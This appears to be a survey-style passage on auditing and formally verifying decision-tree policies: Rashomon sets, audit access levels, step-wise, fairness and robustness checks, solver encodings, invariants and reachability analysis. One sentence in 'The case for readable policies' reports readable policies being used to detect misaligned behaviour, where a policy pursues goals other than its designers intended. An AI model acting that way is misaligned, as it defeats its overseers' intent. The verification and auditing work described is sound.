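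*Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to list every tree that scores close to the best one. A tree's score is its error rate plus a small penalty for each leaf. On data about reoffending in Florida, with a penalty of 0.005 per leaf, about 10¹² trees scored within 15% of the best. That margin is generous. If the best tree had six leaves and an error rate of 30%, its score would be 0.33, and another tree with six leaves would qualify with an error rate of almost 35%.

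Rules with the same accuracy can treat individuals very differently. Two rules that are each right for 90% of people can disagree about 20% of them if they make their mistakes on different people. *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (2025) cites several studies in which equally good models gave conflicting predictions for a substantial part of the data. When a bank's decision tree rejects an applicant, the tree correctly explains the rejection, but not why the bank uses it instead of an equally accurate tree that would have accepted them.

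A company can take advantage of this by picking the tree that suits it best, and deploying the tree doesn't prevent that. The auditor now knows what the policy does, but may still wrongly believe that an accurate rule has to use, say, the applicant's age. Even policies that behave identically can have different explanations. Among the 82 taxi networks, some relied on fuel more than on the taxi's east–west position, and others did the reverse.

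Xin, Cynthia Rudin and colleagues see the variety as an opportunity. With a list of all the good trees, users can choose one that is fairer or makes more sense to them. They can also see which features a good tree needs. In a survey about coupons for bars, how often people went to bars was the most important feature in every good tree. In the reoffending data, the number of earlier offences was very important in some good trees but not necessarily in all.

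*Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) adds methods for finding the fairest of the equally accurate models, and a formula for the probability that a person's result changes from one model to another. An auditor could use these methods to find a fairer tree and ask a company why it didn't choose it. However, Xin and colleagues' list doesn't carry over directly to control tasks, because it is based on errors in single predictions, while a policy's quality depends on whole runs.

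### What does the auditor need to see?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) distinguishes three kinds of access. With black-box access, auditors can only send inputs to a system and observe its outputs. White-box access adds the system's inner workings, such as a network's weights. Outside-the-box access covers information about training and deployment, including data, documentation and the results of internal tests. Casper and colleagues argue that white-box and outside-the-box access allow much more scrutiny than queries alone.

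*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least queries, because their results show how the system actually behaves. The two positions are compatible, and the problems in this section support both. Querying the running system can reveal that it differs from the tree on paper, which reading the tree cannot. But queries are a poor way to find the one state in a thousand where a robot fails to brake.

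| What the auditor may miss | Does it remain if the readable policy is deployed? | What the auditor needs besides the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions on a path that don't matter | Yes | A short program |
| Bad behaviour over many steps | Yes | A model of the environment, or records of real runs |
| Differences between tree and network | No | Access to the network, if it stays in charge |
| An explanation chosen to look fair | No, unless the company secretly runs another policy | Records of real decisions |
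| Proxies for forbidden features | Yes | Data that include the forbidden feature |
| Selection from many good rules | Yes | The training data and a record of how the company chose |

White-box access in the narrow sense, which excludes training data, would provide little of what the last column lists. The term is ambiguous, however. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts training data as part of white-box access, whereas *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the term typically excludes it. Readers of an audit report that mentions only "white-box access" may therefore be unable to tell whether anyone could check for proxies.

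In practice, outside auditors of the most advanced AI systems often get much less access. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most third-party evaluations still rely on queries alone. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) explains that companies have become more secretive to protect their competitive advantage. It adds that companies' own staff don't see everything either, since outside researchers and users often notice behaviour that never came up in testing.

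*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) describes a method for auditors with limited access to a model. The model's owner evaluates it once on a public sample and publishes the resulting statistics. Auditors can then verify those statistics with roughly the square root of the original number of evaluations, or about 100 for a sample of 10,000 people. This reduces the work of checking a claim such as "the approval rates differ by two points", but it doesn't help an auditor who doesn't yet know what to ask.

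*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) describes a test of whether queries can uncover unknown faults. The researchers hid flaws in medical prediction models and had GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, audit them. It could run calculations and query the models but not look inside them. Because the researchers planted the flaws, they can count how many the auditor misses, which is impossible in most real audits. They also gave it the weights of two neural networks, neither of which had planted flaws, so this part of the test can show whether seeing the weights leads to false alarms but not whether it helps find faults.

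### The case for readable policies

People who favour readable models can accept everything above. Kohler and colleagues (2026) contrast models that are transparent by construction with explanations added to an opaque model afterwards, which may not reflect what the model computes. Rudin has criticised such explanations on the same grounds for years. This objection doesn't apply when the readable policy itself makes the decisions.

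The remaining problems also affect neural networks, where they tend to be harder to deal with. Finding the conditions that really matter is quick for a tree but, as Izza and colleagues note, computationally hard for several other kinds of model. An auditor can count the men and women in each leaf of a 16-leaf tree, but can't do the same for a network because it has no leaves. According to Kohler and colleagues, readable policies have also already been used to detect misaligned behaviour, in which a policy pursues something other than what its designers intended.

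This is a good argument for choosing a readable policy wherever one performs well enough, but a weaker one for trusting a policy because it is readable. *Fair Enough?* (2023) extends the idea of fairwashing to techniques for building fair models, because a company can pick a simple technique that makes its system look ethical. A short rule list could do the same, especially if nobody asks for the data behind it.

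The argument also doesn't help where no readable policy performs well enough. For example, none of the readable policies described above solved Seaquest, so an auditor of a system that plays it well would have to examine a neural network. A readable imitation of the network could at most suggest where to look.

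## How is one decision of a policy checked against a constraint?

The rule "never accelerate within 10 m of the car ahead" concerns one decision at a time, so checking it requires the policy but no model of how cars move. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) calls this step-wise verification. It defines each check by a region of states and a set of outputs that would be unsafe there. In its example, a robot has an obstacle directly ahead. The region contains every sensor reading that noise could produce in that situation, and the unsafe output is "forward". The policy fails if any state in the region leads to that output.

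The survey covers neural networks, which need special software for this. For a small decision tree, pen and paper are enough.

### Leaves as boxes

Suppose a car follows this tree, with distance in metres and speed in metres per second:

```
if distance <= 8:       brake
else if speed <= 20:    accelerate
else:                   hold speed
```

The constraint forbids accelerating at a distance of 10 m or less. The first step is to write each leaf as a box. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, start at the top of the tree with a box that contains all states. Each test then narrows one of the box's intervals. The threshold becomes the new upper limit on the "yes" branch and the new lower limit on the "no" branch.

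| Action | Distance | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | up to 8 | any |
| Accelerate | above 8 | up to 20 |
| Hold speed | above 8 | above 20 |

The second step is to intersect the forbidden region with every leaf that has the forbidden action. Here only the "accelerate" leaf has that action. Its distances start above 8 m and the forbidden ones end at 10 m, so they overlap between 8 and 10 m. The constraint doesn't limit the speed, so the overlap includes all of the leaf's speeds, up to 20 m/s. Every state in the overlap is a counterexample, such as a distance of 9 m and a speed of 10 m/s.

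If an engineer moves the first threshold from 8 to 10, the "accelerate" leaf starts above 10 m and no longer overlaps the forbidden region. This proves that the new tree meets the constraint in every state. The change also makes the car brake at 9 m and 25 m/s, where it used to hold its speed, even though the constraint allowed that.

Listing all the boxes for a tree with n nodes and d variables takes a number of steps proportional to n · d. A cart-pole tree with 1,024 leaves and four variables has 4,096 intervals, which a computer can compare with the forbidden region almost instantly. A short program can also check 512 leaves that an auditor would otherwise have to read by hand.

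The check is sound and complete, but it covers every state in the region, including impossible ones. In the example, the overlap contains negative speeds unless the engineer rules them out. It may also contain possible states that the car never enters under this policy. These states still break the constraint as written, and showing that the car never enters them requires a model of how the car moves.

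### Distance to the nearest different action

Robustness at a state means that the action stays the same when every variable changes by at most ε. For a tree, a program can calculate the largest such ε exactly. It looks at each leaf with a different action and measures, for every variable, the gap between the state and the leaf's interval. The gap is zero if the value already lies inside. All variables may change at once, so the largest gap determines how far away the leaf is, and the nearest leaf determines the result:

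ε(ŝ) = min over leaves with another action ( max over variables ( gap ) )

At a distance of 6 m and a speed of 25 m/s, the original tree brakes. To reach the "accelerate" leaf, the distance must rise by 2 and the speed must fall by 5, so this leaf is 5 away, the larger of the two changes. The "hold speed" leaf only requires the distance to rise by 2, so the result is 2. The car still brakes at exactly 8 m and holds its speed just beyond that.

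Bastani and colleagues write the distance to each leaf as a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear conditions. Their paper prints "max" where it should say "min". The maximum is not finite, because if one ε is large enough to reach the leaf, every larger ε is too. For an axis-aligned tree, whose leaves are boxes, no linear program is needed, because the distance is the largest gap between the state and the box along any single coordinate. Bastani and colleagues applied the check to their perfect Pong tree, which has 769 nodes, and found values of ε from 0.5 to 2.8 at five random states.

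These numbers depend on the units, because a single ε treats a metre and a metre per second as equally large changes. An engineer should first scale each variable by the size of its likely measurement error. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) describes a check that works for a whole family of distance measures in the same n · d steps. If distance is the sum of all changes, for instance, the "accelerate" leaf in the example is 7 away, not 5.

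A small ε may reflect the data rather than a fault in the policy. Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, tested how often a violation reflects the data. A verification tool checked inputs near each of 2,200 test points for a published classifier and found 258 robustness violations. In 86 cases, too few training examples were nearby to judge. In 35 of the other 172 (20%), nearby training examples had different labels, so a change of output was expected. A large ε does not make a policy good either, because a policy that always brakes is robust to any change but useless for driving.

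### Monotonicity

Some constraints compare two states that can be far apart. In an example from Chandra and colleagues, a university that accepts one candidate should also accept any otherwise similar candidate with a higher grade. A policy is monotonic in a variable if raising that variable, with all others fixed, never lowers the output.

For the car, we can rank the actions from "brake" through "hold speed" to "accelerate" and require that a greater distance never leads to a lower action. This concerns pairs of states, so the program compares pairs of leaves. Take a leaf A with a higher action and a leaf B with a lower one. The pair breaks the constraint exactly when both of these conditions hold:

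- the intervals of A and B overlap in every variable except distance;
- A's lower limit on distance is below B's upper limit.

The original braking tree has three pairs of leaves. "Accelerate" and "hold speed" both start at 8 m, where "brake" ends, so the second condition fails when either is paired with "brake". "Accelerate" and "hold speed" apply at different speeds, so the first condition fails for that pair. The tree is therefore monotonic in distance. A tree with 1,024 leaves has 523,776 pairs, which a computer can still manage.

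Chandra and colleagues consider monotonicity too strict for many tasks, because some outputs should both rise and fall as an input increases. For example, a doctor should worry about a patient whose temperature is very low or very high, but not about one in between. Chandra and colleagues propose looking for "glitches", where the output changes and then changes back within a small range of inputs. In one of their examples, a university rejects students with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts one with 8.65. They also found a glitch in a model they trained to estimate how likely a breast lump is to be malignant. As one measure of irregular cell shape rose slightly, the estimate dropped sharply and then jumped back up. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this was an anomaly.

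### Changing only a protected attribute

The fairness condition from the first section requires that changing only a protected attribute, such as sex, never changes the decision. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Global Fairness Verification of Tree-Based Classifiers*, call a violation causal discrimination. The check again compares pairs of leaves. Two leaves with different decisions break the condition if their intervals overlap in every variable that isn't protected. Suppose a bank uses this tree, with monthly salaries in dollars:

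```
if salary > 4000:           approve
else if sex is female:
    if salary > 3000:       approve
    else:                   reject
else:
    if salary > 2500:       approve
    else:                   reject
```

Three leaves approve and two reject, so six pairs of leaves give different decisions. Only one of these pairs overlaps in salary. The tree rejects women who earn up to $3,000 and approves men who earn between $2,500 and $4,000, so a woman and a man who both earn $2,800 get different decisions.

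A tree that tests sex can still pass the check. If both thresholds were $3,000, the test on sex would not change any decision, though the approval rates for men and women could still differ.

If a tree fails, the bank may still want to know which applicants it treats equally. Calzavara and colleagues' program looks for simple conditions under which the decision can't depend on the protected attribute. For this tree, the conditions are "salary above 3,000" and "salary up to 2,500". The alternative, cutting the problematic boxes out of the space of all applicants, can produce an enormous number of fragments when there are many variables, so the program searches for short conditions first and adds longer ones later. A user can stop it at any time, and every condition found by then is valid.

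A single pair of applicants proves that the tree breaks the condition but does not show how widespread the problem is. In *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) count the affected regions. The bank's tree uses three salary thresholds, which give four salary bands for each sex and eight regions in total. Two are affected, those for women and men with salaries between $2,500 and $3,000. For larger models, the paper's program estimates the count within a guaranteed margin of error. The count does not show how many people are affected, because a narrow salary band could contain most of the bank's applicants or none.

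### Oblique tests and loops

An oblique test divides the states along a slanted line, so the leaves are no longer boxes and can't be checked one interval at a time. The verifier has to search for a state that satisfies all the tests on the path to a leaf and also lies in the forbidden region. If the region has straight edges, this search is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. Checking the whole tree takes one linear program per leaf.

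With a single oblique test, the calculation is short enough to do by hand. The one-test cart-pole policy from earlier pushes left whenever

−0.16 − 0.31 · position − 2.1 · velocity − 6.6 · angle − 2.3 · angular velocity > 0.

Suppose the constraint is never to push left when the pole leans more than 5° (0.087 radians) to the right and both velocities lie between −1 and 1. All the weights are negative, so the sum is largest when every variable is as low as possible. At a position of −2.4, an angle just above 0.087 and velocities of −1, the sum is about 4.4, so the policy pushes left and breaks the constraint. But in this state the pole is already swinging to the left and would be upright within a tenth of a second. Pushing left may well be the correct action, in which case the engineer should change the constraint rather than the policy.

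Robustness also differs, because small changes in several variables add up. With the cart centred, the pole upright and nothing moving, a change of 0.024 radians in the angle alone reverses the action, as calculated earlier. If all four variables change in the unfavourable direction, a change of about 0.014 in each is enough to reverse it.

In a programmatic policy, each route through the if-statements plays the part of a leaf. The number of routes can grow quickly, since 20 independent if-statements in a row allow about a million. With loops, there may be no limit at all. This program estimates how far the car needs to stop if it loses 5 m/s every second:

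```
needed = 0
v = speed
while v > 0:
    needed = needed + v
    v = v - 5
if distance <= needed: brake
else:                  accelerate
```

Suppose the constraint forbids accelerating when the distance in metres is no greater than the speed in metres per second, meaning the driver would cover that distance in a second or less. A program can check this by writing out the loop a fixed number of times. Four passes are enough to check all speeds up to 20 m/s, but not higher ones.

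One argument covers every speed. If the car is moving, the first pass adds the full speed to `needed`, and later passes only add positive numbers. So `needed` is at least the speed, and the car brakes whenever the distance is no greater than the speed. If the car is stopped, `needed` is 0 and the car brakes at a distance of 0. A statement that stays true from one pass to the next, like "`needed` is at least the speed", is called a loop invariant. People or software can often find one, but no algorithm can settle such questions for every possible program.

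### Ensembles of trees

Many practical models combine dozens or hundreds of trees by adding their outputs or taking a vote, and such an ensemble can also serve as a policy. In Jain, Cascioli and colleagues' *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, each action has its own ensemble, and the policy takes the action with the highest total. Nobody can read hundreds of trees as one rule, but each tree still divides the input space into boxes.

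An ensemble of trees can be robust even when some of its trees are not, so checking the trees one by one isn't enough. The 2023 paper by Calzavara and colleagues gives an example with three trees that vote. A variable has the value 11 and may change by up to 2, so it can range from 9 to 13. The first tree changes its vote at 10 or below, the second above 12, and the third doesn't change its vote in this range. The first two trees are therefore not robust, but the ensemble is. No value is both at most 10 and above 12, so at least two trees always vote as before.

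A program that adds up the worst case for each tree would report a false alarm here. It can resolve this by splitting the range at 11. In the lower half only the first tree can change its vote, and in the upper half only the second can, so the majority holds in both. Similarly, verifiers for neural networks calculate limits on the outputs over a region and, when these are inconclusive, divide the region and try again.

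An exact check has to consider which leaves can be active at the same time. With 10 trees of 16 leaves each, there are 16¹⁰ combinations, about a trillion. Many are impossible because their boxes don't overlap. Chen and colleagues find the possible ones by using the fact that if every two boxes in a group overlap, all of them share a point. A program can therefore combine the first two trees, keep only the overlapping pairs of leaves, combine these with the third tree, and so on. This doesn't work for oblique leaves, since three triangles can overlap in pairs without all sharing a point.

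For K trees with at most n leaves each and d variables, Chen and colleagues show that the time needed for the check grows no faster than the smaller of nᴷ and (2Kn)ᵈ. With 100 trees of 8 leaves, nᴷ has 91 digits. With two variables, (2Kn)ᵈ is about 2.6 million, so even a large ensemble is easy to check, but with 20 variables it has 65 digits.

Probably no method is fast for every ensemble. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) prove in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* that deciding whether an ensemble's total can be positive is NP-complete. They show that any fast method would also quickly solve 3-SAT, a logic puzzle for which nobody knows a fast method. Each puzzle is a list of clauses such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and the task is to choose values for the variables that make every clause true.

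A puzzle with 13 clauses can be turned into an ensemble with one tree per clause. Each tree outputs 1 if its clause is true and −13 if it is false. The total is 13 if all the clauses are true and at most 12 − 13 = −1 if any is false, so it can be positive only if the puzzle has a solution. According to Calzavara and colleagues' 2023 paper, later work found that the problem remains hard in most cases even when every tree has only one test. Chandra and colleagues prove that finding glitches is NP-complete for trees of depth four, and Naik and colleagues cite a similar hardness result for the check on protected attributes.

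One way to avoid this problem is to train only ensembles that are easy to check. Calzavara and colleagues require thresholds on the same variable in different trees to be more than twice the permitted change apart. In the example, the thresholds would have to differ by more than 4, which rules out using both 10 and 12. A permitted change to one variable can then affect at most one tree, so a program can check the trees separately and combine the results in polynomial time. The restriction loses some accuracy on unaltered data, but the researchers consider the loss acceptable.

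### Handing the problem to a solver

General-purpose solvers can handle all these cases in one framework. As with toy Pong, an engineer describes the policy and the violation as conditions, and the solver either finds a counterexample or proves that none exists.

An SMT solver accepts the conditions almost as people write them. For the car, these are the three rules of the tree, together with "distance ≤ 10" and "the action is accelerate". The solver also accepts oblique tests unchanged. A loop with a fixed number of passes becomes a longer formula, with new copies of the variables for each pass.

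A mixed-integer program, the format that SPOT uses to search for the best tree, only accepts equations and inequalities. Kantchelian and colleagues use one set of variables for the tests and another for the leaves. For the braking tree, let p₈ be 1 if the distance is at most 8, p₁₀ be 1 if it is at most 10, and q be 1 if the speed is at most 20. The variables b, a and h are 1 if the active leaf is "brake", "accelerate" or "hold speed". The conditions are:

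| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p₈ ≤ p₁₀ | A distance of at most 8 is also at most 10 |
| b + a + h = 1 | Exactly one leaf is active |
| b = p₈ | The car brakes exactly when the first test holds |
| a ≤ q ≤ 1 − h | The second test separates the other two leaves |
| a = 1 and p₁₀ = 1 | The car accelerates at 10 m or less |

If a is 1, then b and h must be 0, so p₈ is 0 and q is 1. Setting p₁₀ to 1 then satisfies every condition. This solution corresponds to a distance between 8 and 10 and a speed of at most 20, the same overlap as before. After the engineer moves the threshold to 10, the third condition becomes b = p₁₀. Now b would have to be both 0 and 1, so there is no solution, and the tree is safe.

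For an ensemble, each tree has its own leaf variables, and one more inequality requires the trees' total output to be high enough for the forbidden output. An ensemble of 100 trees with 8 leaves each needs 800 leaf variables and at most 700 test variables, instead of a list of all 8¹⁰⁰ combinations of leaves. The solver uses branch and bound to discard many combinations at once, but it can still take exponential time in the worst case.

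Kantchelian and colleagues leave out oblique trees, whose tests on the same variables don't follow a simple order like p₈ ≤ p₁₀. An engineer can include an oblique test by writing two inequalities, one for each outcome. A large constant added to the first keeps it from having any effect when the test variable is 0, and a large constant in the second does the same when the variable is 1.

In practice, solvers can often handle large ensembles despite the worst-case difficulty. Chandra and colleagues report that their tool handled most problems with up to 1,000 trees of depth eight within about an hour and a half. When an approximate answer is enough, specialised methods can be much faster. Chen and colleagues' method took 12.6 seconds per image to calculate a lower bound on ε for a 200-tree ensemble that recognises handwritten digits, while a mixed-integer solver took about ten minutes.

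Jain and colleagues compared two general solvers with Veritas, a tool built for tree ensembles, as part of a check over whole runs. Veritas was at least ten times as fast except on the smallest problems, where one of the general solvers was about as fast. However, Veritas only accepts regions that are boxes. To search only states where, for example, y − x = 3, the researchers add trees to the ensemble. For each pair of whole numbers that breaks this condition, such as x = 1 and y = 3, one added tree lowers the total of the action being checked so far that the policy can't choose it. The number of added trees grows exponentially with the number of variables in the condition, so this works best when each condition involves only a few variables.

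## How is a policy checked over a whole run?

A policy can pass every check on single decisions and still reach a bad state, as the shower example showed. To rule this out, a checker has to follow the whole loop, in which the policy chooses an action, the action changes the state, and the policy responds to the new state. A person can do this by hand when the state is a single number.

### A set the system never leaves

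Suppose x is the level of water in a tank, from 0 (empty) to 1 (full), and a policy adjusts it once an hour:

```
if x <= 0.6: add 0.3
else:        subtract 0.5
```

The level x must stay between 0 and 1. Over an hour, levels from 0 to 0.6 rise to between 0.3 and 0.9, and levels above 0.6 fall to between 0.1 and 0.5. Any permitted starting level therefore leads to one between 0.1 and 0.9, which is also permitted. The same argument applies to every later hour, so the constraint holds forever.

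If the threshold is 0.8, the argument fails. Levels above 0.7 and up to 0.8 now rise by 0.3 and end up above 1. Starting from an empty tank, the run is:

0 → 0.3 → 0.6 → 0.9 → 0.4 → 0.7 → 1.0 → 0.5 → 0.8 → 1.1

The tank overflows at the ninth step. Someone who had checked only eight steps would have found nothing wrong.

The proof for the threshold of 0.6 uses an inductive invariant, a set of states with three properties:

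- it contains every start state;
- from every state in it, one step leads to a state that is also in it;
- no state in it breaks the constraint.

The set of all permitted states doesn't always qualify, even if the policy is safe. Suppose the threshold is 0.6, the level starts at exactly 0.3, and the constraint is that it must never fall below 0.15. The level cycles through 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 0.4, 0.7, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, so the constraint holds. But the set of all levels from 0.15 to 1 is not an inductive invariant, because it contains 0.62, which the tank never reaches but which would lead to 0.12. The eight levels the tank reaches form a smaller set with all three properties. It is usually much easier to check a proposed set than to find one that qualifies.

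### Writing a run as one formula

An SMT solver can check several steps at once if the formula contains a separate copy of the state for each step. Engineers call this unrolling. For the tank with a threshold of 0.8, the first step is

(x₀ ≤ 0.8 ⇒ x₁ = x₀ + 0.3) and (x₀ > 0.8 ⇒ x₁ = x₀ − 0.5),

where "⇒" means "if the left side is true, so is the right side". The later steps look the same, with x₁ and x₂, then x₂ and x₃, and so on. The engineer adds the start, x₀ = 0, and the violation, "at least one of x₁ to xₙ is above 1". With n = 8 the formula has no solution, which proves that the tank doesn't overflow within eight steps. With n = 9 the solver returns the run above.

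Bastani and colleagues used this method on toy Pong. The state has five variables, two for the ball's position, two for its velocity and one for the paddle's position. The screen is 30 units wide and 20 high, the paddle is 8 units long, and the ball moves up or down by 1 to 2 units per step. The tree's tests and the edges that the ball can hit divide the states into regions S₁ to Sₖ. Within each region Sᵢ, a linear function fᵢ gives the next state. Step t therefore becomes

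φₜ = (sₜ₋₁ ∈ S₁ ⇒ sₜ = f₁(sₜ₋₁)) ∧ … ∧ (sₜ₋₁ ∈ Sₖ ⇒ sₜ = fₖ(sₜ₋₁)),

where "∧" means "and". The paper prints "or" here, which must be a slip. An implication is true whenever its left side is false. If the tank formula had "or" in the middle, x₀ = 0 would make the second implication true whatever x₁ is, and the solver could let the level jump from 0 to 5.

A formula with a fixed number of steps doesn't cover a game that can go on forever, so the researchers combined it with an inductive argument. They used the solver to check that a ball in the upper half of the screen returns there within 40 steps, which is enough for even the slowest ball to fall the full height and climb back up. Missing the ball ends the game, so a ball that returns hasn't been missed, and the same proof applies from its new position. To simplify the formula, they considered only balls that start out falling and checked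 that they rise again.

In the solver's counterexample, the paddle swings back and forth near the edge. Bastani and colleagues tried two separate repairs. One was to add a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in the region where the tree had gone wrong. The other was to leave the tree unchanged and lengthen the paddle from 8 units to 9. The solver then proved for each repaired version that the ball always comes back. No check took longer than five seconds. The neural network that the tree imitated did not fail in this case, but the researchers could not tell whether it failed in others.

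For cart-pole they had no such inductive argument, so they checked only ten steps. The equations of motion aren't linear, so they used a linear approximation, which is accurate while the pole is nearly upright. The solver proved in 1.5 seconds that the tree with a single test keeps the pole up for those ten steps.

This is a weak guarantee. Ten steps last a fifth of a second in the usual version of the task, and a useless policy can keep the pole up for about that long. Even the trivial trees in Kohler and colleagues' cart-pole experiment scored about 10. The proof also applies to the approximate equations, not the exact ones. Bastani and colleagues suggest replacing the approximation with upper and lower bounds on the true motion and looking for an invariant, as in toy Pong. König and colleagues have since proved safety for many more steps, and found trees that pass the ten-step check but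 break the constraint before step 200.

### Proving that the pole settles

The standard proof of stability uses a Lyapunov function. This is a function V that gives every state a number, much like the height of a marble in a bowl. If the target state is 0, V must meet three conditions in a region around it:

- V(0) = 0;
- V(s) > 0 for every other state s;
- V falls over time from every other state, so its rate of change, ∇V(s) · f(s, π(s)), is negative. Here f gives the rate at which each variable changes.

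If the conditions hold at every state where V ≤ ρ, for some number ρ, then V can only fall along a run that starts in this set. The run therefore stays in the set, which makes the set an inductive invariant, and the run also approaches the target.

Suppose a vehicle on a straight line should stop at x = 0, and its policy sets its velocity. If the velocity is always −x, then V = x² works, because its rate of change is 2x · (−x) = −2x², which is negative everywhere except at the target. If the policy can instead choose only the velocities 1 and −1, and chooses once every 0.1 seconds, a vehicle at x = 0.05 moves to −0.05, then back to 0.05, and so on. It stays within 0.05 of the target but never stops there.

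The cart-pole tree with the perfect reward has the same problem. It must push the cart left or right with a fixed force at every step, so even if the pole is upright and nothing is moving, the next action sets the cart moving. As described earlier, the reward didn't favor policies that come to rest, but no such policy exists with only these two actions.

To obtain a stable policy, Bastani and colleagues allowed forces of any size up to a maximum and replaced the teacher with an iterative linear quadratic regulator. This control method calculates forces from a model of the system and guarantees stability for the linear approximation. The resulting tree still had one test and two leaves, but each leaf contained a linear formula for the force. It also earned the full reward of 200.

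They looked for a Lyapunov function of the form V(s) = sᵀPs, a sum of the squares and products of the four state variables, weighted by the entries of the matrix P. A program can prove that such an expression is never negative by rewriting it as a sum of squares. For example, x² − 2xy + 2y² equals (x − y)² + y², which can't be negative. The program first chose P for the linear approximation, then searched for the largest ρ for which V still falls under a more accurate degree-five polynomial model of the motion.

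This took 3.9 seconds and proved that the system settles from every state in which all four variables are within 0.03 of zero. After more than ten minutes, an exhaustive search of the states had verified a region with only 10⁻¹⁵ of the volume. However, the guaranteed box contains only about 13% (0.6⁴) of the usual start states, which range up to 0.05 from zero in each variable.

The method analyses only the leaf that contains the upright position. According to the paper, the proof holds in the part of the region V ≤ ρ that lies inside this leaf's box. But V can fall while one of the variables grows, just as a swing losing energy to friction still moves outwards, so a run that starts in this part could cross into the other leaf, where a different formula sets the force. Choosing ρ small enough for the whole region to fit inside the box would prevent this.

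For neural policies, researchers often train a second network as the Lyapunov function and then verify that it meets the conditions. Marzari and colleagues point out that this only moves the verification problem to the second network, which is as hard to check as any other.

### Following sets of states

A formula with one copy of the state per step does not cover what happens between steps. A ball thrown upwards at 5 metres per second returns to the hand after about a second, so someone who looked only once a second would think it had never moved, even though it could have hit a lamp one metre above the hand. *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that also covers the time between decisions.

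The policy observes the state at regular intervals and keeps each action until the next observation. The method starts with the set of all start states and repeats these steps for every interval:

1. Send the set through the tree. If all its states pass a test, the whole set takes the "yes" branch, and if none do, it takes the "no" branch. Otherwise, split the set in two.
2. For each resulting piece, calculate one set that contains every state the system can be in during the interval, and another that contains every state it can be in at the end.
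3. Compare the states during the interval with the error states.
4. Start the next interval from the sets at the end of this one.

If no set overlaps the error states before the time limit and every run ends in the goal, the policy meets the reach-avoid constraint.

In the tank example, the threshold of 0.6 splits the interval from 0.5 to 0.7 in half. The lower half moves to between 0.8 and 0.9, and the upper half to between 0.1 and 0.2. A single interval from 0.1 to 0.9 would cover both, but it would also include the levels between 0.2 and 0.8, which the tank can't reach in this step. The method therefore follows the two pieces separately. With 16 leaves, each piece can split into as many as 16 at every step, so ten steps could produce 16¹⁰ pieces, about a trillion. Usually, though, a piece crosses only a few thresholds, and it doesn't need to split if the leaves on both sides give the same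 action.

The checker can sometimes extend a proof to unlimited time. Suppose the level starts between 0.25 and 0.30:

[0.25, 0.30] → [0.55, 0.60] → [0.85, 0.90] → [0.35, 0.40] → [0.65, 0.70] → [0.15, 0.20] → [0.45, 0.50] → [0.75, 0.80] → [0.25, 0.30]

After eight steps the interval is the same as at the start, so no later step can produce a new level. This is called reaching a fixpoint. The eight intervals together form an inductive invariant, which proves that the level never falls below 0.15.

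For physical systems, the main difficulty is keeping the sets small. Suppose the true set is a square that turns by 45° in every step, and the checker encloses it in an upright square each time. Each new square has sides about 1.41 times as long as the last, so after ten steps they are 32 times as long, although the true set hasn't grown. Researchers call this growth the wrapping effect. Eventually the enlarged set overlaps an error state and the checker raises a false alarm.

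Schilling and colleagues reduce it by describing sets with Taylor models. A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval for the remaining error, and it can record how variables depend on one another. For example, the diagonal line from the first section, on which x equals y, is x = t and y = t for t from 0 to 1, with no error. When a test splits a set, however, the researchers replace the pieces with boxes because the exact pieces are hard to calculate, and this is their largest source of error.

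They tested the method on trees that imitate neural networks:

| System | Nodes in the tree | What they proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor, a drone with four propellers | 177 | It reaches the end of a corridor without leaving the corridor | 84 seconds or 6.5 minutes |
| Cart-pole | 5 | The pole stays within 0.06 radians (3.4°) of upright forever | 15 or 40 seconds |
| Acrobot, a double pendulum | 7 and 9 | The free end swings up to the required height | 101 and 113 seconds |
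| Mountain car | 9 | The car reaches the top within 132 steps | 7 or 16 seconds |

Where the table gives two times for one tree, the paper's own table and text disagree.

The cart-pole result goes much further than the ten-step proof, covering the nonlinear equations, the time between decisions and an unlimited number of steps. The method followed the system for 25 intervals, or half a second, and found a fixpoint for the angle and angular velocity. The tree tests only these two variables, and the cart's position and velocity don't affect how the pole moves. Because the fixpoint doesn't include the cart's position, the proof doesn't show that the cart stays on the track. Nothing in the tree steers the cart back to the centre, so it could roll past the limit of 2.4 units while the pole stays balanced. The constraint in the first section, which covers both the pole and the cart, remains unproven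 for this tree.

Some of the other proofs cover only a small range of start states. The acrobot proof covers two sets, and the start angles within each vary by no more than a thousandth of a radian. The mountain car proof covers start positions between −0.505 and −0.445. König and colleagues note that earlier proofs for mountain car, including this one, cover only 15 to 30% of the usual start positions.

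For the quadrotor, other researchers had already verified the neural network that the tree imitates. They had to divide the start states into 16 parts, and each part took 10 to 59 minutes, for a total of about 3 to 16 hours. Verifying the tree took at most 6.5 minutes without any division. The two teams used different software, so the policy's form may not explain the whole difference.

The choice of software matters. When Schilling and colleagues gave the cart-pole problem to a general tool for systems that mix continuous motion with sudden switches, it analysed four of the 25 intervals in 22 seconds, then got stuck at the first split. Their method is faster because it looks up which branches of the tree a set can enter, whereas the general tool tries every possible switch.

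### Grouping states

Another approach, called predicate abstraction, uses yes-or-no conditions (predicates) to divide the states into a limited number of groups. It then determines which groups the policy can move between. Jain and colleagues apply this approach to ensembles of trees.

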